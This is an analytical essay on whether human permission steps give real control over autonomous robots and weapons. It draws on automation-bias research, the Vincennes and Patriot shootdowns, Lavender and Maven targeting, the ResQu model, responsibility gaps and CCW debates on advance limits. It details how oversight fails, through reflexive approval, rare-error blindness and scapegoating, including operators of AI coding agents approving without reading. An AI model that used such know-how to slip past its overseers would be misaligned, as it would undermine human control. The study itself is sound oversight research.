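Researchers don't agree on why people miss rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a June 2026 paper, argues that searchers disengage from the task more often when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions another explanation, that people get into the habit of pressing the "absent" button and press it too soon. The two explanations call for different designs, because a few seconds to take back an approval could help someone who pressed the button from habit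 but not someone who wasn't paying attention to the picture.

People in these experiments searched for objects, while someone answering a permission prompt has to judge a proposal, so the miss rates may not carry over exactly. More direct evidence comes from a review of automation research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

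A better machine can therefore make its human checker less effective while making the system as a whole safer. Suppose two robots each make 1,000 proposals, and the miss rates from the search experiments apply. If 500 of the first robot's proposals are wrong and the operator misses 7% of them, 35 bad proposals get through. If ten of the second robot's proposals are wrong and the operator misses 30% of them, three get through. The second robot is much safer, but mainly because it makes fewer mistakes, so its maker would have less justification for pointing to the operator as the safeguard.

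Programmers face a similar permission step when an AI coding agent asks to run a command or change a file. A high approval rate could mean that they approve without reading, or that most requests deserve approval. Programmers can usually test the result and restore an earlier version of the file, so it may be reasonable for them to approve quickly and fix the occasional mistake. This limits the comparison with bomb disposal, where a technician can't undo an explosion.

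### When the machine is often wrong

Human confirmation is more useful when a machine raises many false alarms. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, studied 16 missions in which several robots searched for objects such as ropes, drills and mannequins representing survivors. The missions followed the format of the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Four were hour-long runs in caves, and the other 12 were half-hour runs on an outdoor course in Brisbane, where the researchers compared two ways of working.

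In six of the Brisbane runs, the operator could redirect the robots or take over the driving. In the other six, the robots explored by themselves. They found 90 of 96 objects with an operator directing them and 81 when they explored alone. An operator confirmed the robots' detections in both sets of runs, so the nine extra objects show the value of steering rather than of a permission step.

The detectors had to find objects in places unlike those in their training images, so the team set them to report anything that might be an object and accepted many false alarms. Human confirmation was useful because the contest limited how many reports a team could submit. In the final, each team had 45 reports for 40 hidden objects. The operator compared each detection's picture with its position on the map and submitted it only if the two agreed. In the cave runs, operators filtered out most of the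 false alarms.

Robinson and colleagues called this confirmation essential, but they had no runs without it, so they didn't measure how much it helped. Their reasoning is convincing, though, because an operator who constantly rejects proposals can't easily fall into the habit of accepting them. The operator also had two kinds of evidence to compare. The setting was forgiving too, since a wrong answer used up one of the team's reports and hurt nobody.

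Even so, the operators were slower when they were also directing the robots. They took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds otherwise, and then another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds. The researchers hadn't asked them to be quick, and there were only two operators, each of whom had done about 100 runs. A less experienced person who had to drive a robot and approve its proposals might find it harder to do both well.

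### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Crew members had told the captain that the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter, and he had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire.

The ship's Aegis combat system, which combined its radar and other data, had recorded the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. The large screens in front of him didn't show whether an aircraft was going up or down, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings on a smaller display. The US Navy's inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had probably distorted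 what the data showed.

Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, arguing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The choice was less clear than that. The system held data that pointed to an airliner, but people had to find and interpret those data while their colleagues were calling out something else. The captain was in effect approving an attack on a target that his crew had described wrongly.

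During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries made the opposite error twice. On 23 March, one of them shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the aircraft had not answered the battery's electronic request for identification. So the operators saw what looked like a missile coming straight for them, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

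In March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado that the system had mistaken for an anti-radiation missile. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the causes included overly broad criteria for recognising such missiles and crew training that had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. According to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had held their fire. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

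Horowitz and Kahn describe the two shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. They say the units' established practice was to default to the automated settings. An operator who hesitated would have gone against both that practice and what the system displayed, with very little time to check whether the system was right.

The crews that shot down Flight 655 and the Tornado both needed a quick way to check one piece of information against another. The Vincennes crew needed to see that Flight 655 was climbing, and the Patriot crew needed to see that the supposed missile could be an aircraft returning to base. Telling operators to trust machines less might have saved the Tornado, but it wouldn't have helped Flight 655. Both crews also believed that waiting could get them killed, which none of the experiments could reproduce.

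### Lavender and the war in Iran

Israel's campaign in Gaza raised a different worry, that officers might have to approve so many targets that they gave each one hardly any attention. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported on Lavender, a system that it said marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.

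The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues concluded from later Washington Post reporting that the claim that officers had only seconds was probably wrong. On that account, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders would accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

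An outsider can't settle this dispute without records of how long officers spent and what they looked at. The later account doesn't remove the concern about errors, because it places the important decision earlier, when a commander chooses what level of confidence to accept. If that level is lower, more of the names that reach an officer will be wrong, however carefully the officer works. Whether a 20-second approval could count as control is a separate question from whether it took place.

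Less is known about AI-assisted targeting in the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026. US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which analyses images and combines data to help find targets. Kahn and colleagues, relying on Bloomberg's reporting, say it gave senior commanders information for their decisions in minutes, instead of the hours or days it took before. They say such AI support was a key part of how American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

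Using Maven, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had earlier matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A smaller staff can decide faster, but it has fewer people who might notice that a building has changed use or that two records disagree.

None of these figures shows how long anyone spent on a particular Iranian target, or how often a commander rejected one. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says that reports have linked military AI to serious harm to civilians in Iran and Gaza. The organisation, which advocates a treaty, doesn't explain there whether a faulty recommendation caused any specific death or whether a person had a chance to stop it. The speed of the military campaign is a good reason to investigate how people approved targets, but it isn't evidence that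 they did so carelessly.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The usual recommendation is training. The West Point results are encouraging, but people weren't randomly assigned to the training, so the results can't show how much it helps. The survey of nine countries also suggests that a brief introduction to AI could do harm, since people who knew a little about AI relied on it more than those who knew almost nothing. Long professional experience doesn't seem to protect radiologists or security officers from missing rare targets. Training is more likely to help if it covers the particular system's mistakes, which is what the Patriot crew lacked.

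Another idea is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice, so that they can form their own view and leave a record of it. Participants in the drone experiments did this, but still reversed most of their decisions when the robot disagreed. Everyone in the aircraft experiments also decided first, including the cadets, who rarely followed wrong advice. These experiments show that deciding first doesn't solve the problem, but they can't show whether it reduces it, because none included a group that saw the advice first.

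Holbrook and colleagues still thought the approach worth testing for life-and-death decisions. They cited earlier research on planning healthy meals, in which measures that made people think more analytically reduced their reliance on AI. Two such measures are giving people time to deliberate before the advice appears and showing the advice only when they ask for it. A disposal robot could use either by sending the plain image first, then adding its coloured box and confidence score after a delay or on request. This would be less useful in a survey where software has already picked a few images out of thousands, because the reviewer would know that the software had detected something in every one.

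*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several measures that have failed to eliminate people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Showing searchers which parts of an image they hadn't looked at didn't help. Filming them improved their performance in general, but no more for rare targets than for common ones. Making them wait before answering didn't eliminate the effect, and results are mixed on whether adding a second searcher reduces it. The mixed results matter for weapons and bomb disposal because requiring a second person's approval is an obvious way to strengthen a permission step.

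Planting known targets has had more success. Many countries require airports to use a system called threat image projection, which inserts a fake picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Supervisors use the results to monitor screeners and send those who do badly for more training.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planting targets also helps people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among L shapes, with a T present in 10% of the ordinary trials. The students found more of the ordinary targets when the researchers added 50 extra trials with feedback. Grouping these trials in one block or scattering them through the task made no clear difference. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. In later experiments, the benefit appeared to come from making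 targets seem more common and to depend on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones.

Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people read each scan. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer.

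A mine-survey team could plant test cases in its reviewers' queue fairly safely, using old images with known mines or deliberately wrong labels. Doing so during a live disposal or attack would be much riskier, because the software must never carry out a planted proposal, even if somebody approves it. The planted mistakes would also have to resemble the machine's real ones. A team can copy errors it has already found, but reviewers who practise on those may be no better at catching new kinds of error.

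## Does pressing approve amount to control?

Everyone in those experiments could have rejected the machine's advice, and the Vincennes and Patriot crews could have held their fire. On one view, that freedom gave them control, even if they used it badly. On another, a person has almost no control if their answer hardly depends on what the machine proposes.

### What a permission step secures

If the operator refuses, the robot doesn't act, so every action depends on a human decision. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe an earlier formula that scores this kind of dependence. It calls a person's choice "pivotal" if a different choice would have changed the outcome, and gives the person's responsibility as

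1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the choice pivotal. Suppose a committee of five passes a motion unanimously. No member could have blocked it alone, and two others would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each member scores a third. With a permission step N is zero, because the operator could have blocked the action alone. The operator therefore scores 1, the maximum.

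The power to refuse can be valuable even if the operator rarely uses it. Refusals may be rare because most of the robot's proposals are right. Approval also links a named person to each action. If the robot lifts something that explodes, investigators can ask the operator what was on the screen and why they approved the lift. Investigators can examine the software but can't blame or punish it. An operator who expects such questions may also check more carefully before deciding.

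Firlej and Taeihagh's typology separates direct control, which concerns how much a system depends on a human, from indirect control, which concerns how far people can trust its performance. A permission step provides direct control, but it makes an unreliable robot safer only if the operator notices the robot's mistakes.

### An answer that never changes

An operator who approves every request does not control the robot, even if the robot can't act without approval. The robot can't move without a charged battery either, but the battery doesn't control it. Both are necessary for good and bad actions alike, and if the team removed the permission step, the robot would do exactly what it does now.

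The United States made a similar point in a working paper it submitted to the CCW talks in August 2018. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* warns about an operator who approves strikes by reflex.

In American terms, an operator who approves by reflex has control but lacks judgment, while supporters of meaningful human control would say that this control isn't meaningful. The choice of word matters a great deal in treaty negotiations, but neither side regards such an operator as a safeguard.

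The United States added that automation can improve human judgment by taking over basic tasks and giving the operator more time to understand the situation. It said a machine sometimes serves a person's intentions best by taking control away, and gave the example of a US Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground, then hands it back to the pilot. The pilot doesn't want to crash, so the system does what the pilot intends. Similarly, a disposal robot that drives itself could leave its operator free to study the object, provided the operator isn't given a second robot to run in the time saved.

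The operator also needs enough time to refuse. Human Rights Watch (2025) made the same point about kill switches in a statement to the CCW's expert group.

A defender of permission steps could reply that the step gives operators an opportunity for control, and that if an operator approves by reflex, the fault lies with the operator or the training. That may be right, but a manufacturer who calls the robot safe because a human approves its actions is relying on operators to use that opportunity, and needs evidence that they do.

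### Two operators with the same buttons

In the invented road case, suppose that the disposal robot inspects 1,000 objects over several months, of which 100 are real ordnance. Its software flags 95 of these and mistakenly flags 90 of the 900 harmless objects. The robot asks permission to remove each flagged object, so the operator answers 185 prompts. It drives past the other 815 objects, five of them real ordnance, without asking.

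Operators A and B use the same permission step. Operator A approves 97% of the prompts, whatever they show. Operator B studies each picture and asks for another angle if it is unclear. B stops 63 of the 90 mistakes but wrongly refuses about five of the correct proposals.

| | Real ordnance | Harmless objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on the road | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Robot asks to remove | 95 | 90 | 185 |
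| Operator A approves | about 92 | about 87 | about 179 |
| Operator B approves | about 90 | 27 | about 117 |

About 51% of the robot's proposals concern real ordnance, and so do about 51% of those A approves. A refuses 3% of prompts at random, which stops about three mistakes by chance but also leaves about three real explosives on the road. Of the proposals B approves, 77% concern real ordnance.

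Both operators score 1 on the pivotality formula for every action the robot takes. Operator A approves 97% of proposals and operator B approves 63%, but these rates would not show who was more careful without knowing how often the robot was wrong. A better test compares how often each operator refuses bad proposals with how often they refuse good ones. A refuses 3% of both, while B refuses 70% of the bad ones and about 5% of the good ones.

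It is less obvious that B does the better job on this road. B spares the team about 60 needless removals but leaves two more real explosives in place than A does. If a removal takes ten minutes and nobody rechecks refused objects, the team might reasonably prefer A. Letting the robot remove everything it flags might be better still, since that would remove all 95 real explosives. If a technician rechecks every refusal, they should find B's five errors, but they would have to examine 68 objects instead of about six with A.

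The balance would be very different if the robot were a weapon proposing to fire at people, because B's care would then prevent about 60 attacks on people who were not lawful targets. So the value of an operator's influence depends on what the machine will do after approval and what happens after a refusal.

### Measuring the operator's influence

Douer and Meyer found the pivotality formula unsuitable for designing systems because it applies to one known past event and leaves out chance. Their ResQu model (short for "responsibility quantification") measures how much the human contributes on average across the situations the system is likely to meet. It does this using entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain result has zero.

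For a weapon that classifies each object as a target or not a target and leaves the final choice to an operator, the measure is

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Y is the machine's classification and Z is the outcome, an attack or no attack. H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the outcome, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once an observer knows the classification. In the model, all of that remaining uncertainty comes from the human. A score of 0 means the classification determines the outcome, and a score of 1 means it provides no information about the outcome.

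For the two operators on the road, Y is whether the robot flags an object and Z is whether it removes the object. If the robot doesn't flag an object, it certainly won't remove it, so those 815 objects leave no uncertainty. For the 185 flagged objects, the calculation runs as follows:

- *Operator A.* An outcome that occurs 97% of the time has an entropy of 0.194 bits. Averaged over all 1,000 objects, that is 0.185 × 0.194, or 0.036 bits. The robot removes about 179 objects in 1,000, which gives a total uncertainty of 0.679 bits. A's score is 0.036 / 0.679, or about 5%.
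- *Operator B.* B approves about 63% of prompts, which has an entropy of 0.949 bits and averages 0.176 bits over the 1,000 objects. The total uncertainty is 0.521 bits, so B's score is about 34%.

These scores fit the impression that B has much more influence than A. But the formula doesn't account for whether a refusal was right, and a few more imaginary operators show how much that matters.

| Operator | Correct proposals approved, of 95 | Mistaken proposals approved, of 90 | ResQu score |
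|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 95 | 90 | 0% |
| A | about 92 | about 87 | 5% |
| B | about 90 | 27 | 34% |
| Is always right | 95 | 0 | 41% |
| Tosses a coin | about 48 | 45 | 42% |
| Is always wrong | 0 | 90 | 42% |

An operator who decides by tossing a coin scores slightly higher than one who never makes a mistake. An operator who leaves every real explosive on the road and removes only rubbish scores the same as the coin-tosser. All three have a lot of influence over what the robot does, and the score is a reasonable measure of that influence, but only the operator who never makes a mistake has good judgement.

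Douer and Meyer model their weapon and its operator using signal detection theory, which has a separate measure of that judgement. This measure, called sensitivity or d′, is how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart. A and the coin-tosser refuse good and bad proposals at the same rate, so their d′ is zero, while B's is about 2.1. A team would need both measures to show that its permission step worked, since an operator may be good at spotting mistakes but have orders to approve them anyway.

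The ResQu score also depends on which cases the team counts. If it left out the 815 objects that the robot ignored, the machine's output would be "flagged" every time. That output would not help an observer predict which objects the robot removed, so A and B would both score 100%. The full version of the formula also counts everything the machine measured and calculated, including the confidence score on the screen. If B refused every proposal below a certain confidence score, the machine's output would determine every outcome and B's score would fall to zero. B's score of 34% therefore depends on B contributing something to the decision that the software doesn't.

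### When better machines leave less to the operator

Douer and Meyer applied their measure to an imaginary weapon that recommends attacks. They assumed an ideal operator who knows how reliable the machine is and optimally combines its advice with independent information. The operator's score fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and was close to zero when the machine was more than three times as good. When the machine was less than a third as good, the operator was almost fully responsible for the outcome.

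When the operator and the machine were equally good, the score was 40% to 60% if both were skilled, because the operator gained a lot from the machine's advice. It was 60% to 80% if both were poor, because bad advice gave the operator little reason to change their mind.

A low score can therefore result from sensible behaviour. An operator who knows the machine is much better at the task should follow it most of the time, and a designer could raise the operator's score by making the machine worse. The score also rises if the operator and the designer disagree about how serious different mistakes are. For instance, an operator who cares far more than the designer about sparing civilians will sometimes overrule even a very accurate machine. In one comparison, a large disagreement of this kind raised the operator's score from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

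Douer and Meyer concluded that simply requiring a human in the loop is misleading. In their view, people have significant responsibility only when they add something, such as an independent source of information or a better choice of action. Otherwise armed forces may put people into systems just to satisfy a rule. For a disposal team, this supports giving the operator a second camera or the local survey records, which the software hasn't used, rather than a larger copy of the image it has already classified.

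In the model, a permission step and a veto can produce the same score, because the operator always makes a choice and the only difference is whether that choice requires an action. Douer and Meyer acknowledged that they had left out time. The score also doesn't cover an operator who never answers, which is when the two arrangements differ most. Because the model assumes that the system's behaviour doesn't change over time, it would miss an operator who starts like B and becomes like A after a month of correct proposals.

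The two researchers measured causal responsibility, meaning how much a person contributes to what happens. They distinguished this from role responsibility, the duties an organisation assigns to someone. A's job may be to check every proposal, and A may deserve all the blame for not doing so, even though A's causal score is only 5%.

### How an oversight rule can protect a bad system

Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that a permission step can do harm even if the robot would have done the same without it. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that the policies assume, without testing, that people can do this effectively, but the evidence suggests that they can't. People often fail to notice an algorithm's mistakes,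 and when they overrule it they often make the decision worse.

Green argued that such policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms. An agency that would struggle to defend a program on its merits can point to the official who reviews its output. The agency and the supplier then have less reason to fix the program, and they can blame the official if it harms someone. In disposal work, a purchaser might accept a detector that makes 90 mistakes in 185 prompts because "a human checks every one", but if that human is A, the check will not remove the mistakes.

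Green told the Financial Times that the people who oversee Google's automated decisions about Gmail accounts have a tight schedule and many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). A disposal team with 185 prompts to answer while a road is closed could face the same time pressure and workload.

Green's survey covered government algorithms in general, so it doesn't show how well officers review targets or how well technicians review suspect objects. B also shows that oversight can work, at least in theory. But Green's main claim is that an agency should have to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight it proposes. He argues that the public should then be able to review and approve that case. A clearance organisation could meet the first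 demand by testing its operators on a few hundred known objects and publishing how many mistakes they stopped. Armed forces could run similar tests, but they would probably resist publishing the results.

Removing the permission step wouldn't repair a flawed detector either. It would take away a person who might occasionally prevent a disaster, and it would let the robot act when the operator was absent. Green's argument is a reason for purchasers not to accept the permission step as proof of safety, but it isn't a reason to buy robots without one.

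### The responsibility gap

The last argument for approval was that we can name the person who gave it. Without such a person, there may be nobody we can fairly blame. Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the ordinary idea that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between suitable alternatives.

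Matthias argued that the manual for a traditional machine determines who has control. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who leaves a candle too near the curtains is responsible if the house burns down, but the manufacturer is responsible if the fire starts because the candle explodes.

A machine that learns during use doesn't fit this division. Matthias imagined a Mars vehicle that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses those records to choose its route. It drives into a hole. The operator didn't steer it there, and the programmer wrote a sound program, but the vehicle chose its route using what it had learned since landing. Matthias concluded that nobody had enough control over the decision to be responsible for it.

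In another of Matthias's examples, software looks for lung-cancer cells in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also makes it raise more false alarms, and these can greatly distress patients. Matthias considered having a human expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He called this the "trivial solution" and rejected it because people had developed the software for places where no expert was available.

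The objection is weaker for a disposal robot. The robot replaces the technician's body rather than their expertise, so a qualified person can still check its proposals from a safe distance. The objection is stronger for a survey organisation that uses software because it has far more drone images than its staff could study. An expert can check the images the software marks, but checking every image would defeat the purpose of the software.

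Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), which predates the Article 36 paper of the same name, extended the problem to war crimes. Sparrow asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon killed people in a way that would count as a war crime if a soldier had done it. He considered three candidates. The designers built the weapon to make its own choices, so its choices aren't theirs. The commanding officer couldn't predict or control what it would do. The machine can't be meaningfully punished. Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017) quotes a passage in which Sparrow accepted that an army could insist on blaming the officer, but only by sometimes blaming officers for "actions over which they had no control". Sparrow concluded that using such weapons was unethical.

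A permission step solves Sparrow's problem only if the approver, who becomes a fourth candidate for responsibility, meets the conditions that Matthias set out. An operator whose picture has frozen doesn't meet them, and would be a scapegoat.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studied automated systems, called the human who takes this kind of unfair blame a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when a complex system fails, the human nearest to it can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame, but this protects the technology's reputation at the human's expense.

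Her first case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. After an automatic shutdown, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error.

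Elish acknowledged that the operators made the accident worse. But engineers had designed the misleading control room, and managers had left a troublesome pipe in service for weeks rather than shut down the reactor. They had more control over the conditions than the operators did, and early press coverage focused much less on them.

Elish also discussed the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly. Whenever Uber's system was driving, it disabled the car's built-in safety features, including automatic braking. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, and video showed her looking down shortly before the crash. Within days the local police chief was suggesting that Uber probably wasn't at fault and that the driver might face charges. She may have been negligent, but Uber had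 given her the job of watching a machine that seldom requires intervention, which people do badly.

In another of Elish's examples, Tesla proposed in 2015 that a car in autonomous mode should change lanes only after the driver gave permission by clicking the turn signal. The company's chief executive, Elon Musk, stressed that year that drivers could not abdicate responsibility. The click would require the driver to take part in each lane change and would also create a record that the driver had agreed to it.

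Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggested two reasons why they didn't blame the operators. The operators had almost no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation had pointed to the manufacturer. She thought crumple zones were more likely right after a highly publicised accident. Her evidence is a handful of well-known cases chosen to explain the idea, and she was writing mainly about public perceptions in the United States. It doesn't show how often courts or armies blame the wrong person.

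By this account, a disposal operator is exposed to blame. If an object explodes when the robot lifts it, the log will record who pressed "approve" and when. It may not record that the camera was dirty, that a purchaser had ignored the detector's error rates, or that a supervisor had asked for faster answers. A single log entry would also look the same for operator A and operator B. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the whole record, including the refusals and what was on the screen each time.

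That record might justify blaming A. If A had a clear picture, plenty of time and real authority to refuse, then A failed to do the job by approving nearly everything, and is not a crumple zone. If A had to answer 185 prompts in an hour from poor pictures, the person who designed the work bears more of the blame. The approvals could be identical in both cases, so a fair judgement depends on the conditions in which A gave them.

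### Commanders and states remain answerable

The United States rejected the idea of an accountability gap, arguing in its 2018 paper that machines are not "intervening moral agents", so people who use an autonomous weapon remain responsible for the decision to use force. Commanders must make the legal judgements, and both they and the operators answer for how they use the system, even if nobody controls it manually. Under the American position in 2026, those who design or approve a weapon are also responsible, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

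Some philosophers have answered Sparrow along similar lines. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already divides responsibility among people who make different decisions, and can do the same for autonomous weapons. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept a "blank check" for whatever the weapon does. That person would be responsible because of that agreement, even without any other causal connection to a particular killing.

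These replies show that unpredictability is a poor excuse. A commander who sends out a weapon without knowing what it will do has made a bad decision before the weapon chooses any target, and can fairly be blamed for it. The blank check is harder to accept. It ensures that someone will answer, but Sparrow objected that the officer would be taking the blame for events outside their control, and consenting in advance doesn't give the officer more control. A general promise to take responsibility also may not prove the intent or knowledge that a war crimes conviction usually requires.

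Part of the disagreement comes from using "responsibility" to mean several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four. There may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain to those affected why the harm happened, no official who can account for it to the public, or nobody who understood and carried out the duty to prevent it. A general who accepts responsibility in advance may fill the third gap by answering to a parliament or an inquiry, but may still be unable to explain why the software marked a particular house, and may have done nothing to prevent that mistake.

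Under Additional Protocol I, a state that is party to a conflict is also responsible for everything its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation if they break the law. This is true even if the operator was inattentive or there was no operator. Victims' governments can therefore hold the state liable with or without an approver's name, which makes the name less important than supporters of permission steps suggest.

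In their Lieber Institute article, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani think the American approach may offer real flexibility, but warn that it could become "more formal than substantive" without stronger safeguards, such as minimum procedures for reviewing targets and stricter requirements for high-risk functions. The chain of command can spread responsibility fairly only if the people in it could have acted differently. A commander who sets a pace that allows only a glance at each target affects every approval that follows, and the operator who presses the button has the least power to change that pace.

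## Can control be exercised before the machine is sent?

If the pace a commander sets affects every later approval, the commander may have more control than the person who presses the button. Advance authorisation, the main alternative to the permission step, builds on this idea by having commanders decide before launch what a weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times.

The legal case for exercising control before the machine is sent rests on an argument the ICRC made to the CCW's expert group at its August–September 2026 session. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks, the ICRC's delegate said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, though not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. The ICRC doesn't regard this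 as a new rule, because existing law requires users to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do.

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) explain why an autonomous weapon's effects are hard to control in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report from the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Something in the environment triggers the weapon, so the user doesn't choose the particular target or the exact time and place of the strike. In their view, the law requires enough control for the user to be reasonably certain of the effects and able to limit them. They recommended combining limits on the weapon, limits on its environment, and ways for a person to supervise and intervene. A permission step is one way to intervene, so a commander can use it alongside limits set beforehand. It is harder to say whether those limits can ever be enough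 without it.

### What each limit prevents

| Limit | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Attacks on objects outside the class the commander chose | The software mistakes something else for a target |
| Area | Attacks in places the commander hasn't assessed | Civilians enter the area |
| Duration | Attacks based on old information | The situation changes within the time allowed |
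| Number of engagements | A fault that repeats itself on many targets | The first strike is the wrong one |
| Environment | Harm to civilians near a target | Someone gets past the cordon |
| Deactivation | Attacks after the commander has a reason to stop | The order arrives too late or not at all |

The type of target affects how quickly an authorisation goes out of date. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Other objects are lawful targets only because of their purpose, use or location. A civilian bus may become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it is protected again once they have got off and it has returned to civilian use. A commander who authorised a strike an hour earlier might not know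 that. A warship's status is much less likely to change.

The ICRC doesn't think such limits make it acceptable to use autonomous weapons against people. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that it wants to ban only two categories of autonomous weapon: those whose effects users can't adequately anticipate and limit, and those designed or used to target people. Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are no longer lawful targets, and the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which using an autonomous weapon against people wouldn't create a significant risk of breaking the law.

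Limits on area and time work together. Suppose that, in an invented district, civilian lorries that match a weapon's target profile turn up at a rate of two per square kilometre per hour. A weapon that searches one square kilometre for half an hour will come across one of them on average. If it searches a quarter of a square kilometre for five minutes, the average falls to

2 × 0.25 × 1/12 ≈ 0.04

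or about one lorry in every 24 missions. The tighter limits also give the weapon much less chance of finding an enemy vehicle, so the commander needs a good idea of where the enemy is. The commander also needs to know how many lorries to expect, and a road that was quiet yesterday may be full of people fleeing today.

A cap on the number of engagements limits how many wrong targets a faulty autonomous weapon could attack. Norway told the expert group that requiring someone to renew the authorisation after a set number of strikes was a very practical way to keep the results in line with the commander's intentions. Such a cap works like a permission step repeated after every few strikes instead of before each one.

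Limiting the environment takes more than changing the weapon's settings. Boulanin and colleagues suggest using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out for the whole operation. Armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent and often under human supervision, according to the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The ICRC warns that these constraints on places and targets are loosening.

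A weapon can deactivate on a human order or automatically. China pointed out in the September talks that some small weapons switch themselves off when they lose their connection. This is useful because a commander can't send a stop order over a broken link.

All these limits work only if the weapon cannot change them. The text before the expert group would have required a human to make or authorise any substantial change to the mission. Belgium worried that this human could be someone at the manufacturer who approves whatever the weapon proposes, and wanted the text to specify a person operating the system.

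### Seconds to decide, and no link

Singapore objected in the expert group to an Irish proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, which it thought would contradict the whole idea of autonomy. It gave a hypothetical example from air defence, in which threats arrive within seconds, and argued that a person was unlikely to have time to understand them and intervene meaningfully. According to the United Nations transcript, Norway replied that the proposal didn't require constant control. Norway read it to mean that if the law requires a judgement at some point, a person must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point.

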